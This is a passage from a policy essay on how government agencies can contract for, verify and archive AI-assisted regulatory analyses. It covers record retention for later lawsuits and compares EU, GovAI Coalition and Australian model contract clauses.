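Checking citations can miss errors in the analysis. If the consulting firm had read every source correctly but counted the benefits of sensors on balers that already had them, every citation would still have passed. The same would be true if a model had overlooked a better survey or treated a study of large factories as evidence about small ones. Michigan made this kind of mistake when it routinely averaged a worker's pay over a whole quarter, which could lead to a wrong conclusion from correct wages.

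Someone has to rebuild the argument to find such errors, so the agency should require the working spreadsheet, with its formulas. An economist can then change an assumption and see whether the rule's benefits still exceed its costs. The economist can also ask a second person to estimate the answer without seeing the firm's. Both checks need people who know the subject, and the calculation above doesn't show how much of their time is enough.

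### When the model no longer exists

People have six years to challenge most federal rules. Since the Supreme Court's decision in Corner Post v. Board of Governors (2024), the six years start when the rule first injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it. Some statutes set much shorter limits, such as 60 days for many rules under the Clean Air Act.

If an agency drafts an analysis with a model in 2027 and issues the rule in 2028, a company that opens its first factory in 2035 could sue as late as 2041. By then the model will almost certainly be gone. Anthropic put the date 29 September 2025 in the name of one version of Claude and retired it about 14 months later, on 30 November 2026. According to Zava, OpenAI had scheduled its dashboard for testing models to shut down on the same day, so an agency can lose its testing setup along with the model.

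Rerunning the question on a 2041 model would prove little. A different answer wouldn't show what the old model did, and the agency must defend its rule on the reasons and evidence it had in 2028. On the day of drafting, whoever uses the model therefore needs to save:

- every prompt, the files uploaded with it, and any instructions the agency or contractor had added;
- the complete answers, including any that gave a different figure;
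- the name of the product, the exact model version, the settings and the date;
- copies of the pages the model cited or retrieved, because websites change;
- the source file and spreadsheet, with the names of the people who checked them;
- the results of the acceptance test for that version.

Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency relying on a model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it validated the outputs, and why it considers them reliable. An agency can't reconstruct most of this later, so if it saved only the final text, it would have to answer from memory, probably after the staff involved had left.

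With these records, a lawyer in 2041 could settle a dispute about the baler injury rate without the old model, by opening the saved survey page and finding 1.5 in the row for balers. For a figure that exists only because a model produced it, such as a count of public comments supporting a rule, the agency would also have to keep the model's label for each comment and the sample that people labelled by hand. A challenger could then relabel some of the comments and compare the results.

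Employees may worry that saved sessions will expose half-formed ideas, but keeping a session doesn't mean publishing it.

The agency also shouldn't leave these records with the vendor, which under the GSA clause normally has to delete them when the contract ends. The Australian clauses for consultants require a firm to hand over its records on request, but Mallesons points out that this duty lasts only while the firm is using AI to deliver the service. A request made a year after the final report would be too late. The simplest solution is to make the records part of the delivery and hold back the last payment until they arrive.

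### Terms that help less

**Publication rights.** A right to publish lets people who have a reason to check the work find errors in it, as the baler manufacturer did. However, vendors disclose less when they expect competitors to read what they disclose. One vendor interviewed for *Disclosure or Marketing?* complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that anyone can get it through a public records request. An agency can reduce this problem by insisting on the right to publish its own test results and the sessions behind its published figures, while keeping the vendor's internal test reports confidential.

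**Disclosure of AI use** costs almost nothing and tells the agency which reports need closer checking. California requires bidders to notify the state in writing if they intend to deliver generative AI or use it in the work, according to the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025). However, disclosure depends on firms being honest and knowing what their staff do. Deloitte had a policy of telling clients about AI, but its Australian staff didn't follow it. A general statement that a firm "may use AI" is also of little help to an economist who needs to know which figures came from a model, whereas the source file shows this line by line.

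A contract can require the vendor to tell the agency when it changes its model. Rules take months or years to write, so the model may well change between the proposed rule and the final one. The notice is useful only if the agency has a test ready to rerun and then rechecks the important figures.

A right to audit a vendor's documents, systems and staff can uncover problems that no outside test would, such as a weakness the developer knew about but never mentioned. But an audit takes weeks, needs experts that agencies lack, and usually comes long after the official has signed. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's AI, recommends that buyers secure documentation, operational data and evaluation results before deployment. Buyers could then use the information in the purchase itself.

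The newest outside audits, which six companies agreed to in December 2026, concern the company and not one agency's use of its product, so agencies shouldn't expect them to find and correct errors in a particular analysis. A developer with excellent controls could pass even if a consulting firm copied the wrong row of a survey into a federal rule.

**Exit rights.** An agency that can leave easily has more influence over every other term. Veterans Affairs could drop its survey tool easily because the tool had never gone into production. Leaving prevents future errors but doesn't correct past ones, which can become harder to trace if the agency loses its saved sessions. The contract should let the agency take those records in a format other software can read.

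**Warranties and indemnities.** These terms come last because they take effect only after somebody else has found the error. Vendors have little reason to be careful if mistakes cost them nothing, but developers' standard terms promise no accuracy and cap what they owe, and indemnities mostly cover intellectual property claims. Withholding payment puts more pressure on a consulting firm, and the agency can do it without going to court. One warranty worth asking for is a promise that the vendor has disclosed the weaknesses it knows about, because no test the agency runs can reveal what the developer chose not to mention.

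### Model terms outside Washington

Several governments have written standard AI terms that agencies can copy.

| | EU high-risk clauses | GovAI Coalition form | Australian terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Optional contract clauses | Questionnaire for vendors | Optional clauses for consultants, and a template for buying cloud AI |
| Testing | In the buyer's own environment, on request | Asks what data the vendor used for testing | Consultants check AI output; acceptance testing is optional in the template |
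| Records | Supplier hands over logs when the contract ends | Not covered | Consultants keep detailed records of AI use |
| Audit | Once a year and after a major change | Asks whether the agency can see existing studies | Optional audit of AI records |
| If the vendor falls short | Automatic default after a missed deadline | Nothing in the form | Agency can reduce payments afterwards |
| A consultant's own chatbot | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

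The EU terms are the strongest on audits. Under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a buyer can interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the audit's conclusions. The supplier must fix defects by the buyer's deadline. The buyer normally pays the supplier a reasonable fee, but owes nothing if the audit finds a breach. That removes part of the deterrent to requesting records in the Horizon contract, under which the Post Office could be charged for a request even when the record proved the system wrong.

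The EU clauses are weaker on accuracy. They require the supplier to achieve an "appropriate" level, which the buyer must define in an annex that is left blank. An agency that can't decide how to test an assistant will also find it hard to fill in the annex. The supplier's indemnity covers intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, but not wrong answers. The supplier must log events that signal a risk or a major change, so the logs might not include each prompt and answer.

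Buyers may not use the full version of the clauses much. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and decisions on benefits, but not drafting a cost-benefit analysis. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a lighter, customisable set for purchases outside that list. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells expected most AI purchases to fall under the lighter set. Both sets are voluntary, so an agency could still choose the full version.

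The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* includes questions about what kinds of errors the system makes, which conditions make them more likely, and whether a customer can stay on the current model after an update. The questions about errors could have prompted the baler assistant's vendor to mention scanned tables. But the form has no penalty for a false or empty answer. An agency can add one by attaching the completed form to the contract and making payment depend on its accuracy, although some vendors would then answer even more cautiously.

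Australia's terms suit regulatory analysis best because some of them apply to a consultant's own use of AI. In March 2025, the government published clauses for contracts where a supplier may use AI in its work. AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), a summary by the government's legal service, lists the duties of approval, checking and record-keeping that later went into Australia's standard consulting documents. Mallesons warns that the approval duty covers even background research, so an agency that insisted on approving each use could delay its own project. The agency can instead approve a system for several uses at once.

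The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* makes it easier for a buyer to get money back. Paying doesn't count as admitting that the product met the contract, and the buyer can adjust payments retrospectively if it decides that the product didn't. A US agency that pays for a report and uses it may have accepted it without meaning to, so similar wording would have helped the baler agency. The template also makes terms unenforceable if a vendor imposes them by having a user click "I agree".

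However, the template marks acceptance testing, audits of AI records and document retention as optional. A hurried buyer could omit all three and still have the right to reduce a payment, but would be much less likely to discover a reason to do so.
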